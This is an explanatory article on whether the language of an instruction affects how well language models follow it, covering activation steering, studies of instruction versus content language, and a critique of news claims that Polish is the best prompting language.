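# Which natural language best steers language models, and whether control can do without language

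## Directing a language model with words and with internal changes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People direct these models mainly by writing to them. A user types a question, and a developer who builds a product on the model writes instructions that the user may never see. Models respond somewhat differently to the same request in English, Swahili or Chinese, so people ask which language works best for instructions. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering numbers inside it while it runs, which raises the question of whether controlling a model requires language at all.

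### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that people give a model. In a chat product, it usually has at least two parts: a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends setting the language of replies in the system prompt because an instruction there stays stable across every turn of a conversation.

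Before the model processes this text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI (2024), the developer of the GPT models, described a format in which the fields attached to a message, such as its author's role, become part of the same sequence of tokens as the message. "Answer briefly" becomes a handful of tokens in that sequence, and the same request in another language may take more.

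The model then swaps each token for a vector, which is a list of numbers. For what happens next, much later work follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On their account each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the model reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In slightly simplified notation, the update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for layer l is

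hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention part adds and f is what its feed-forward part adds. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions: as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, it reads from all the earlier positions as well as the current one. That is how two words at the top of a prompt can shorten a reply hundreds of tokens further on.

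The model converts the vector from the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

A person can intervene while the model runs by changing either the text or the activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can add a vector to the residual stream, as a layer does, and the remaining layers then work from the changed value. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Prompting and editing activations leave the weights unchanged, and a person can undo either immediately by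 deleting the sentence or removing the vector. Most people who use a commercial model can prompt it but can't edit its activations.

### One request, made in two ways

A developer who wants short answers would ordinarily add a sentence to the prompt, such as "The answer should be brief." Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, got the same effect without the sentence. For this test they used Microsoft's Phi-3, which, like the other models in the paper, was small even for 2024. They computed a steering vector for brevity, which is roughly the average difference between the model's activations with such a sentence in the prompt and without it. They then multiplied the vector by a chosen weight and added it to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position.

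The prompt asked for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower, and did not mention length. Phi-3 wrote 324 words with the weight at 0, 228 at 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20, and a single 23-word sentence at 40. Replies to a set of 50 prompts also became shorter as the weight rose.

The vector's weight can be adjusted more finely than the wording of a prompt, which can only go from "brief" to "very brief" with no guarantee of the effect. But the weight isn't measured in words or sentences. Stolfo and colleagues judged it impractical to compute a separate vector for every possible limit, so a precise request like "at most three sentences" still had to go into the prompt, and the vector could then reinforce it. Steering also made the models repeat themselves or produce nonsense in a few cases across their experiments.

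### Four languages in one exchange

"Which language works best" is ambiguous because a single exchange can involve four languages. The instruction language is the language used to tell the model what to do. The content language is the language of the text or question the model works on. The reasoning language is the language of the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. The output language is the language of the final answer.

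In ordinary work, the instruction, source text, reasoning and answer can be in different languages. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, imagine a Spanish-speaking employee who writes an instruction in Spanish, pastes in an English email thread and asks for a summary in Chinese. The model may well reason in English, since reasoning models often default to it even when the prompt is in another language (*Isolating the Language Shell*, 2026).

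A simple test of French against English translates everything, which gives runs A and B below.

| Run | Instruction | Content | Reasoning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | English | English | English |
| B | French | French | French | French |
| C | French | English | English | English |

If A scores higher than B, the French instructions may be the cause. But the model may equally have understood the French content less well, reasoned less well in French, or understood everything and written a poor French answer. A and C differ only in the instruction, so the instruction is the only candidate cause of a gap between their scores. Any claim that a certain language is best for prompts, including the often-repeated claim about Polish, needs a comparison like the one between A and C.

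Zhan and colleagues found that the output language affected success much more than the instruction or content language. They ran 20 models on short tasks in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese as instruction, content and output language. A response counted as a success only if it had the right meaning, language and form. Averaged over the other conditions, the success rate ranged from 70.6% when the answer had to be in Chinese to 81.9% when it had to be in English, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. Changing the content language moved the rate by 2.9 points, and changing the instruction language moved it by 1.8. Translating the whole test at once would therefore have mostly measured how well models write in each language.

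Spanish instructions scored highest in that study, at 75.5% against 74.4% for English, but such a small gap is weak evidence that Spanish works better. Human checkers overrode 7.3% of the automatic judgements in a sample of routine outputs, and errors that even slightly favoured one language could produce a gap of that size. The tasks were also short, and all three languages have plenty of text online.

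Reasoning language is harder to hold fixed, because a model may not use the language it is asked to reason in. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) varies the language of a mathematics problem and the language of the reasoning independently, and writes the start of the model's reasoning in the desired language. However, the system message is always in the reasoning language too, so the design cannot show which instruction language works best.

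Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, have published a plan for a fuller study but no results so far. They will group runs by the reasoning language they assigned, even when the model used a different one. This matters because a model may switch to English mainly on hard problems, and dropping those runs would then make the assigned language look better than it is. Such a careful comparison requires many runs. The core of the plan has 47,520, covering 240 problems, eight languages, three models and three limits on the length of reasoning.

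### What "best" can mean

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Anthropic publishes its models' scores on Global-MMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages, as percentages of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.6% in French and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 97.7% and 87.0%. On this test, a strong model loses little accuracy when the language changes, but a weaker one can lose a good deal. Because the questions also change language, the scores reflect more than the effect of the language used for instructions.

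French and Yoruba differ in resource level. A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training and a low-resource language has little, but there is no agreed line between the two. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that they used four groups of criteria: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as datasets and software tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers did not agree on which data. Quechua has millions of speakers and still counts as low-resource. Two studies that report results for "low-resource languages" may mean different languages.

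The instruction language that makes a model more accurate can also make it less likely to reply in the intended language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions in several languages, with instructions either in the language of the question or in English. English instructions raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.5% but cut the share of replies in the intended language from 45.2% to 8.4%. They would therefore suit a student who only needs the right letter, but not a company that has promised its customers replies in Hindi. On mathematics problems, however, English instructions lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 57.0%.

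Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on who gave it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If a user's request overrode a developer's instruction merely because it was written in a certain language, that could be a fault.

Consistency means that the model gives the same answer when only the language or the wording changes. It is no guarantee of quality, since a model can be wrong in every language alike. (Tamo and colleagues use "language consistency" for something else, the share of replies in the intended language, which belongs under obedience.)

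The choice of language also affects cost, because providers charge by the token and most tokenizers cut other languages into more pieces than English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) expresses this as a premium, the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number for the same text in English. At a premium of 2, the text costs twice as much and fills twice as much of the model's limited context. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured seven tokenizers in current use and found premiums for French between 1.31 and 1.58. Chinese ranged from 0.95, slightly cheaper than English, to 1.40. Khmer, measured on six of the seven, ranged from 2.4 to 14.3. The premium matters for long documents, long reasoning and a long system prompt that the software resends at every turn, but not much for an instruction as short as "answer briefly". A low token count is not always a saving.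 Zhu and Wang point out that a short reply may come from a model that answered too early, ran out of its allowance or ignored the language it was supposed to use.

The last candidate is manner, which includes tone, warmth, length and the character that the model presents. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to give the model a role in the system prompt, and says that even one sentence affects behaviour and tone. It is hard to measure whether it matters which language that sentence is written in, because manner generally has no correct answer to score against. Length is an exception, since it can be measured by counting words.

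### Control without language, in a weak and a strong sense

"Control without language" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, nobody writes an instruction for the behaviour when the model runs, and the brevity vector meets that standard. In the strong sense, words must also play no part in building, choosing or checking the control. The brevity vector does not meet this standard, because Stolfo and colleagues built it from sentences that asked for short answers. They also used words in their checks, inspecting other vectors by looking at which words each one favoured and having another language model, GPT-4o, judge the quality of replies by answering written questions.

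*Steer2Edit* (2026) comes closer to control without language in the strong sense. To build a vector for short reasoning, it runs a model on a set of school mathematics problems, measures the length of each piece of reasoning, and compares the activations for the shortest 5% with those for the longest 5%. It uses these measurements instead of an instruction to be brief. Language still plays a part, since the problems and the reasoning are text, and people who already had the idea of brevity decided what to measure. *Steer2Edit* adds the vector to the activations while the model runs and, in its proposed method, uses it to edit components of the model itself. By contrast, *VERS* (2026) starts from a written explanation of the model's activations, edits the wording, and derives the steering vector from the edit. Simply adding either vector at run time requires no written instruction, so both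 work without language in the weak sense.

Commercial products offer controls that look similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* presents a "verbosity" setting, with the values low, medium and high, that developers can use to change the length of responses without rewriting their prompts. But a setting can still reach the model as tokens, like the message fields in OpenAI's 2024 format. In that case, the model receives a written instruction that the developer doesn't see.

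The two questions call for different experiments. To find the best instruction language, researchers have to change only that language, keep the model and tasks the same, and report results separately for each meaning of "best". To find out whether control can do without language, they have to intervene on activations. Reading activations is not enough, because a probe, which is a method for extracting information from them, may detect a trace of brevity that has no effect on what the model writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a clean intervention that adds a vector at layer 40 at every token position and varies only the vector's strength. The software always picks the most probable next token, which removes randomness, and a run at strength zero serves as the control. A full test would also measure behaviour that nobody meant to change, since Ostermann and colleagues warn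 that a model's activations often encode several concepts at once and that changing one may shift others.

An intervention of this kind can establish control only in the weak sense, because a vector made from sentences and one made from counts might shorten replies in the same way. Establishing control in the strong sense requires checking whether the researchers used words to make, choose or test the vector.

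## The claim that Polish is the best language for prompts

In late October 2025, news outlets began reporting that AI models work best when prompted in Polish. The reports were based on *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well language models find information in very long texts in 26 languages. On the longest texts, Polish came first with 88% accuracy, English came sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese came fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. But the test changed the language of the long text as well as the instructions, as in runs A and B of the previous section.

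The claim became broader as it spread. Radio Poland's *Polish outperforms English in AI long-context chatbot tasks* (2025), published on 27 October, mentioned long-context tasks in its headline but said that models "perform best when prompted in Polish". Five days later, Bolanowski's *Polish to be the most effective language for prompting AI* (2025) left long texts out of its headline, though it quoted the researchers mentioning them. Bolanowski also wrote that models including DeepSeek had responded to identical inputs in all 26 languages, but Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 only in English, and the inputs differed considerably between languages. On Facebook, the Polish Patent Office called Polish the most precise language for giving commands to AI.

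Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, was more careful in explaining that the result concerned large amounts of text, but still described the tests as "complex AI tasks". It put Russian second, whereas Bolanowski put French second and Russian fifth.

Marzena Karpińska, one of the four researchers, rejected the claim in an interview with the Polish Press Agency. "We have not researched this at all," she said, according to Science in Poland's *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say*. The team had built a tool to test how well models extract information from long texts, which the article compares to pressing Ctrl+F. She said the difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant, and the choice of books might explain why Polish did slightly better.

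### What the models had to do

The OneRuler benchmark has seven tasks. Five are versions of the "needle in a haystack" test, in which the researchers hide a sentence in a long text, in this case a book, and ask the model about it. A typical hidden sentence is "The special magic number for 'apple' is: 7888231", and the model has to return the number.

The simplest version has one needle. The second has four needles with different keywords, and the model must pick the right one. In the third, all four needles share a keyword, and the model must list all four numbers. In the fourth, the question covers more than one keyword. In the fifth, no needle matches the question, so the correct answer is "none". In the two remaining tasks there is no book, and the model must name the ten most common words in a long list. In the harder task, the common words appear 20 times each and the others 10 times,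 and no model scored above 1%.

Kim and colleagues ran every task with prompts of about 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. They used 50 examples for each combination of task, language and length, or 5,200 prompts per task for each model. They wrote the instructions in English, and native speakers translated them into the other 25 languages. They ran the full test on six models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and two each from the Llama and Qwen families. The ranking reported in the news covers only the five needle tasks at the two longest lengths.

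The models did not have to draft a letter, work through a problem or keep to a tone, so the test had little in common with what most people mean by prompting. A language could rank first on it and still be a poor choice for any of those tasks.

### How much one model contributes

Polish led English by an average of 4.1 points across six models, but a single model can strongly affect an average over so few. At 128K tokens, o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. That 25-point difference would give Polish an average lead of 4.2 points at 128K even if the other five models had each scored the same in both languages.

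The 128K scores show that o3-mini-high alone could produce a lead of this size at that length, but it may not explain the whole published lead, which combines 128K and 64K scores with equal weight. If it did equally well in the two languages at 64K, it would account for only about half of the combined 4.1-point gap, or 2.1 points. To account for all of it, the model would have to trail by about 24 points in English at 64K as well. These figures are approximate because Kim and colleagues left out refusals and cases where a reasoning model used up its tokens before answering, so the six models don't carry exactly equal weight.

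At least two of the six models, however, must have done worse in Chinese than in English. Chinese finished 21.8 points behind, and a single model can move the average by at most 16.7 points, even if it gets everything right in one language and everything wrong in the other.

A likely reason for o3-mini-high's poor accuracy in English is that the prompt for every needle task included an instruction to answer "none" if the text contained no such number. Kim and colleagues tried the simplest task in English with and without that instruction, and including it lowered o3-mini-high's accuracy by 32 points. The model was answering "none" even though the needle is always present in that task.

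They ran this comparison only for o3-mini-high and only in English, so we don't know how much the sentence lowered accuracy in Polish. The effect can't have been large at 128K, where the model got only 8% of its Polish answers wrong in total. The English wording may have encouraged "none" answers more strongly than the Polish translation did, the needle may have been harder to find in the English book, or the model may be more likely to give up in English. Anyone searching long English documents with that model would have done better to delete the sentence than to translate everything into Polish.

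### Three thousand trials and one book

The Polish lead looks solid if one simply counts trials. Five tasks, 50 examples, two lengths and six models make 3,000 trials per language. The usual test for a difference between two percentages begins with the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 3,000 + 0.839 × 0.161 / 3,000) ≈ 0.009

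That is 0.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 4.1 points is 4.6 times as large, and chance would produce a gap that big less than once in 100,000 tries. On this calculation, Polish almost certainly beats English.

But the formula assumes that the trials are independent, and these came in clusters. Five hundred of the Polish trials came from o3-mini-high, and whatever made that model good at finding Polish needles affected all of them. For judging whether language models in general do better in Polish, the evidence is closer to six observations, one difference for each model, than to 3,000.

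Suppose the difference at 128K was 25 points for o3-mini-high and, using invented figures, zero for each of the other five models. The average difference is then 4.2 points, and the standard error calculated from those six numbers is also 4.2 points. With six observations, an average has to be about 2.6 times its standard error to pass the customary 5% threshold, so this one falls well short. The lead that looked overwhelming across thousands of trials is now one that chance could easily produce. Six probably also overstates the number of independent observations, because two of the models are Llamas and two are Qwens, and models from one family are likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

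The books are a worse problem, because there is only one per language. According to *OneRuler*, the code page by Kim, Russell and colleagues, that book supplies the filler text for all the needle tasks in its language. The Polish text was the third volume of Maria Dąbrowska's novel *Nights and Days*, while English used *Little Women*, Spanish used *Don Quixote* and German used *The Magic Mountain*. Radio Kraków later made the same point, telling Polish listeners that the Polish novel may have been easier to scan than the German one.

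More trials can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the book, because running more needles through *Little Women* only measures performance on *Little Women* more precisely. Separating the two would take several books in each language, preferably the same ones in translation. The translated instructions have the same weakness, since each language had one translator and one set of wordings.

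The books also differed in length, and Kim and colleagues repeated any book that was too short to fill the prompt. The Korean book is 12,279 tokens long, so a 128K prompt contains it about ten times. A stray sentence about a magic number might stand out more in repeated text, or the repetition might confuse the model. Either effect could make the Korean results differ from those of other languages for reasons unrelated to the language itself.

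Nobody had predicted that Polish would win, and Kim and colleagues called the result surprising. Luck affects all 26 scores, and the highest score probably benefited from it more than most. Testing Polish against English as if someone had picked Polish in advance therefore exaggerates the evidence.

The benchmark gives much stronger evidence for a broader finding, that the gap between high- and low-resource languages widens as inputs get longer. On the simplest needle task, the five languages with the largest Wikipedias led the five with the smallest by 11 points at 8K tokens and by 34 points at 128K. Each group's score averages over five books, and the difference is several times larger than the one between Polish and English. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers used too little text in low-resource languages when training the models to handle long inputs.

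### The same length in tokens is not the same length in text

Token counts also differ between languages, and the size of the difference depends on the model's tokenizer. One Tamil document in OneRuler is 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen, almost two and a half times as many.

Kim and colleagues therefore had to choose between giving every model the same text, with different token counts, and giving every model the same number of tokens, with different amounts of text. For their main results, including the Polish ranking, they chose equal tokens because they wanted to study the effect of length measured in the tokens a model processes. As a result, at 64K tokens Qwen searches only about 40% as much Tamil text as Gemini does.

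Using equal text would not have been neutral either. At the ratio in that document, a Tamil text that takes up 64K tokens for Gemini would need about 158K for Qwen, more than the 128K that Qwen2.5 can take in. Equal text is the more useful basis for a company that needs to process Tamil contracts, while equal token counts may be more useful to someone studying how a model handles long inputs.

Kim and colleagues ran the test both ways and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places. Identical rankings score 1. The result was 0.82, so about 9 in every 100 pairs swapped. This close agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of token counts created the broad pattern, with Sesotho and Swahili far below the large European languages. It is weaker evidence about which language comes first, because the top six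 languages in Bolanowski's list are within about four points of each other, and pairs that close swap most easily.

The order depends heavily on the model, as a later run of the benchmark shows. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in ten of the languages. At 64K tokens, Korean led with 74.9%, followed by Japanese (74.2%) and Chinese (74.0%). Italian came last with 67.0%. In the original ranking, Italian was near the top and Chinese near the bottom.

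Ramos and colleagues then gave the model extra training on long texts, and the order at 128K changed again. Korean reached 72.9%, far ahead of Russian in second place with 43.8%, while Chinese and Japanese dropped to the bottom with 24.0% and 21.0%. The short, repeated Korean book may have contributed to that lead, although Korean did poorly with the original six models. Ramos and colleagues did not include Polish or English, so their results don't show which of those two is better. But the results make it hard to believe that a ranking from six models of 2024 and early 2025 describes the languages themselves.

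### The part that did vary the instruction language

OneRuler also includes a smaller experiment that is much closer to the question in the headlines. Kim and colleagues kept the long text in one language and changed the language of the instructions, using only English, Polish and Korean. This is the comparison between runs A and C from the previous section, so the choice of book can't explain a change in the score.

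With an English text of 64K tokens, accuracy fell from 91% with English instructions to 71% with Korean ones. This 20-point drop is the largest effect of instruction language that Kim and colleagues report, and it is about five times the gap between Polish and English that made the news. With a Korean text of 128K tokens, accuracy rose from 61% with Korean instructions to 77% with English ones (78% in the first version of the paper).

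It is also far larger than the 1.8 points that Zhan and colleagues found. Their tasks were short, their models were newer, and they did not test Korean, which might each help explain the difference. Long inputs may make a model more sensitive to how someone asks the question. If a model is slightly worse at Korean, that weakness might lower its score more when a Korean question comes with 64,000 tokens of English than when the task is two paragraphs long. Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

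English instructions did better than Korean ones with both the English book and the Korean book, which suggests that these models followed English instructions more reliably, whatever the language of the text. Matching the instructions to the text therefore helped only with the English book. This evidence covers only two languages, one book in each, and a search task. A person using one of these models to find a fact in a long Korean document would probably have done better to ask in English, but this may not hold for ordinary tasks, where English and the user's own language need to be compared separately.

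## Instructions in English compared with instructions in the user's language

A company whose chatbot answers customers in Hindi, Spanish and Chinese can write one system prompt in English or translate it into each language. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches using 1,000 system prompts. Models answered slightly fewer questions correctly with an English system prompt (50.3%) than with one in the language of the question (51.0%).

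### One thousand prompts and four measures

Zhang and colleagues built each prompt from up to 30 short components, chosen at random from a set of 10,000. Some components assign a role ("You are a mathematician"), some set a style ("Write a humorous answer") and some stress the importance of the task ("This is important to my career"). They ran the prompts on three open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 12 billion weights each. The questions covered academic subjects, hard mathematics and moral judgement, in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi.

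Only the system prompt changed language. A Hindi question stayed in Hindi whether the instructions above it were in Hindi or in English.

Two of the four measures describe accuracy. If Aₗ is the share of correct answers in language l, the mean accuracy A and the variance V across the five languages are

A = (1/5) Σ Aₗ

V = (1/5) Σ (Aₗ − A)²

A low variance means a model does about equally well in every language. Consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer in all five languages. The last measure applies the variance formula to the average reply length in tokens, which roughly indicates whether the model approaches the task the same way in each language.

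| Measure | English system prompt | System prompt in the question's language | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.33% | 50.97% | higher |
| Variance in accuracy | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | lower |
| Consistency | 26.53% | 26.76% | higher |
| Variance in length | 431,338 | 414,644 | lower |

The standard deviation of accuracy across languages, which is the square root of the variance, was about 10.4 points with English prompts and 10.0 with matching ones. For length, the figures are 657 and 644 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report statistical significance only for the two variances, so the evidence that matching prompts make a model more even across languages is a little stronger than the evidence that they make it more accurate. Consistency barely changed, and under either policy nearly three in four questions got a different answer in at least one language.

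The averages slightly understate the effect, because English questions get an English system prompt under both policies. If the whole accuracy gap comes from the other four languages, it averages 0.8 points there instead of 0.64. That is still small, and Zhang and colleagues note that keeping one English prompt saves the work of translating it. They chose models of this size partly because such models are sensitive to a prompt's wording and language, so the effect may be even smaller in larger models.

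### Wording matters more than language

The same experiment shows how much the content of a prompt matters. Instructions to reason step by step were associated with higher accuracy, as were emotional appeals and imagined consequences, such as a $200 tip for a correct answer. Telling the model that it was smart and reliable made no clear difference. Roles and styles were associated with lower accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with instructions to mix languages, for example by translating the question into several languages and combining the insights. The drop was more than four times the gain associated with step-by-step instructions.

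Zhang and colleagues then had a program search for better prompts over 25 rounds, scoring each prompt on a weighted mix of the four measures. To save resources, they searched only among English prompts. The prompts it found raised accuracy over the random prompts by 10.0 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 4.0 for Llama, an average of 7.5. Switching from English to the question's language had raised accuracy by less than a tenth as much.

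Random prompts are easy to improve on, since some of them told the model to answer a mathematics problem in the manner of Shakespeare. A developer who already has a sensible prompt would gain less from rewriting it. The better prompts also didn't help everywhere, since Gemma's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 66.9% to 64.0%. Even so, someone with a mediocre English prompt should probably improve it before paying for translations.

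The search also changed the language of the replies. For Spanish questions, the models wrote about half of their reasoning steps in Spanish with the random English prompts and 95% with the better ones. For Hindi, the share rose from 41% to 71%. In the experiment by Tamo and colleagues, English instructions had caused most replies to be in the wrong language. Together, the results suggest that whether a model replies in the intended language depends on the content of the instructions as well as their language.

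Wording also mattered more than language in a test of GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) asked it to translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They gave the instructions in Chinese, Spanish or English, so here too only the instruction changed language. They also used four kinds of instruction, from a bare request to a brief that included the translator's role, the publication, the readers and the purpose.

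Two experienced translators marked the errors in all 48 translations. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for a minor error, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one. English and Spanish instructions both averaged 8.33, and Chinese instructions averaged 8.20. The 0.13-point difference is little more than one minor error per editorial and was not statistically significant. Translations made with the full brief scored 8.66, compared with 7.84 for those made with the bare request, a gap six times as large.

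With only four editorials, Lai and Li could easily have missed a small effect of language, but they would probably have detected a large one, at least for this task and these three languages, which all have plenty of training text.

### Where English instructions did better

Results from older models give some support to the common advice to write prompts in English. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B on six benchmarks covering 24 languages other than English. When they kept the question in its original language and switched only the instructions to English, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 50.8 to 56.4 in high-resource languages and from 40.8 to 46.0 in low-resource ones. Llama-2 gained 4.8 and 5.7 points, respectively.

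These gains are several times larger than the difference Zhang and colleagues found, and in the opposite direction. Both of Liu and colleagues' models date from 2023, and Llama-2 learned mostly from English text. A model that only partly understands an instruction in Tamil would be expected to do better with one in English, but this advantage should shrink as models improve. However, the two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so the age of the models may not fully explain the opposite results.

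English also did better in a more recent experiment. For *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenarios and asked models to choose which of 14 emotions the person in them would feel. Native speakers of seven languages supplied the correct answers, which often differ by language. When relatives greet you with cheek-to-cheek kisses, the answer is happiness for Arabic speakers and embarrassment for Japanese speakers.

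Dai and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with prompts in different languages, and English prompts generally gave the best results. The most striking case was Gemma on Japanese scenarios with a picture, where it chose the right emotion 44.1% of the time with an English prompt, 39.3% with an Arabic one and 30.5% with a Japanese one.

The scenario stayed in Japanese, but the list of 14 emotions in the prompt changed language along with the instruction, so the model chose from English words in one condition and Japanese words in another. Words for emotions rarely match exactly between languages, and a model may connect a scenario to "contentment" more reliably than to the nearest Japanese word.

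The Arabic result makes the list a plausible cause. Dai and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to its dominance in training data, but that can't explain why Arabic instructions beat Japanese ones by almost nine points on Japanese scenarios. A Japanese list or instruction that happened to work poorly with the model would explain it. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the instruction's language to the scenario's may amplify cultural stereotypes, but they did not test this. Keeping the list in one language and translating only the sentence above it would help to separate these explanations.

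### Translating the question as well

Much of the evidence for and against English comes from experiments that translate the entire task. Liu and colleagues tested this separately by translating each question into English with Google Translate. The closest comparison left the questions in the original language and used an English instruction to reason step by step in English. Translating the question raised GPT-3.5's average by 1.8 points in high-resource languages and by 9.4 points in low-resource ones. Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics in low-resource languages rose from 7% to 50%.

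Llama-2 could evidently do much of the math once the problems were in English. Translation helps here because a math word problem has the same answer in every language and Google Translate handled the low-resource languages better than the model did.

Other questions lose their meaning when translated into English. Liu and colleagues cite a fill-in-the-blank Swahili exam question on a proverb about an open hand and generosity. In the English translation, the possible answers include "long dragon" and "smallpox". A model that knows the proverb in Swahili would have little chance of recognising it in English.

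*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,610 items in 14 languages, with questions that depend on local knowledge of everyday life in 51 countries and regions. Annotators wrote the items in the main language of the place concerned, using GPT-4o to draft some of them, and GPT-4o then translated the items into English. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English, a loss of 8.08 points. Both the scenario and the question changed language, so the result is evidence about translating a task but provides very little evidence about translating an instruction.

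The loss is about 210 questions, too many to put down to chance. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation dilutes cultural nuance. A simpler possibility is that it removes a clue to which culture is meant. Lin and colleagues deliberately left explicit cultural hints out of the scenarios, so the model had to infer the place from vocabulary, idioms and institutions. Suppose someone asks in Vietnamese how much money to put in a wedding envelope. The model can guess from the language that the wedding is in Vietnam, but the English version could come from a guest in Malaysia or California. Naming the country in both versions would show how much of the loss comes from the missing clue.

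Web search may also have contributed. Gemini could search the web in both conditions, and searching raised its score on the original questions by 6.6 points. It scored lower on the English versions with search (36.4%) than on the original questions without it (37.9%). An English question may lead the model to English pages, which are often a poor source for local rules and customs. This remains a guess, because Lin and colleagues tested the English versions only on Gemini 2.5 Pro with search switched on.

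Dai and colleagues' benchmark is also about culture, but English instructions did better on it. The results are compatible because the scenarios stayed in Japanese, so the cultural clue was there whichever language the instruction was in. When a question depends on local knowledge, it is safer to leave it in the user's language. The instruction can be in whichever language works better with that model.

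Whether translation helps also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues took up to 100 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in each of ten languages, and gave models both the originals and English translations. They used Google Translate to put the replies to the translations back into the original language, and GPT-4o compared the two replies. For the Chinese requests, GPT-3.5's reply to the original won 45% of the comparisons and its reply to the translation won 25%, with the rest tied. For Llama-2, the original won 20% and the translation won 50%. The requests and the translator were the same, so the difference is probably because Llama-2 was much worse at Chinese. It did better with translations in all ten languages.

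### One sentence in 101 languages

Instructions in a language that a model knows poorly might confuse it, or might help by showing which language the task is in. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found some support for the second idea in a test of grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and the same sentence with "act". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The benchmark has about 121,000 pairs in 101 languages, including Welsh, Yakut and Hittite.

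Chen and Jumelet put a cue in English, a cue in the sentence's own language, or no cue before each test sentence. For German, the English cue was "The following is a sentence in German" and the native cue was "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch". Each test sentence stayed in the same language regardless of the cue. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each of six families, before and after additional training to follow instructions.

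| Cue | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.85% | 78.32% |
| English | 83.57% | 80.13% |
| Native | 83.98% | 80.61% |

Most of the benefit that Chen and Jumelet report from native-language prompting seems to come from telling the model what language to expect. They conclude that native-language prompting recovers hidden knowledge in low-resource languages, but they calculate the gain by comparing the native cue with no cue. On average, an English cue produces about four fifths of that gain, and the native cue adds only 0.4 to 0.5 points. The native cue may have a larger advantage in the smallest languages, which an average over all 101 languages could hide.

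The native cue's small advantage appeared in ten of the twelve comparisons with the English cue. The clearest exception was the instruction-trained Gemma 4 31B, which scored 79.8% with the English cue and 78.1% with the native one. The cues described a sentence and did not ask the model to do anything, so a model that benefits from reading "this is a sentence in Welsh" in Welsh may still misunderstand a page of Welsh instructions.

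### How much current models lose outside English

Translating a question into English makes most sense when the question means the same everywhere and the model is weak in the original language. Such weakness is becoming rarer. The Global-MMLU scores from Anthropic, again as percentages of each model's English score, show that its strongest models lose little in other languages.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
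|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
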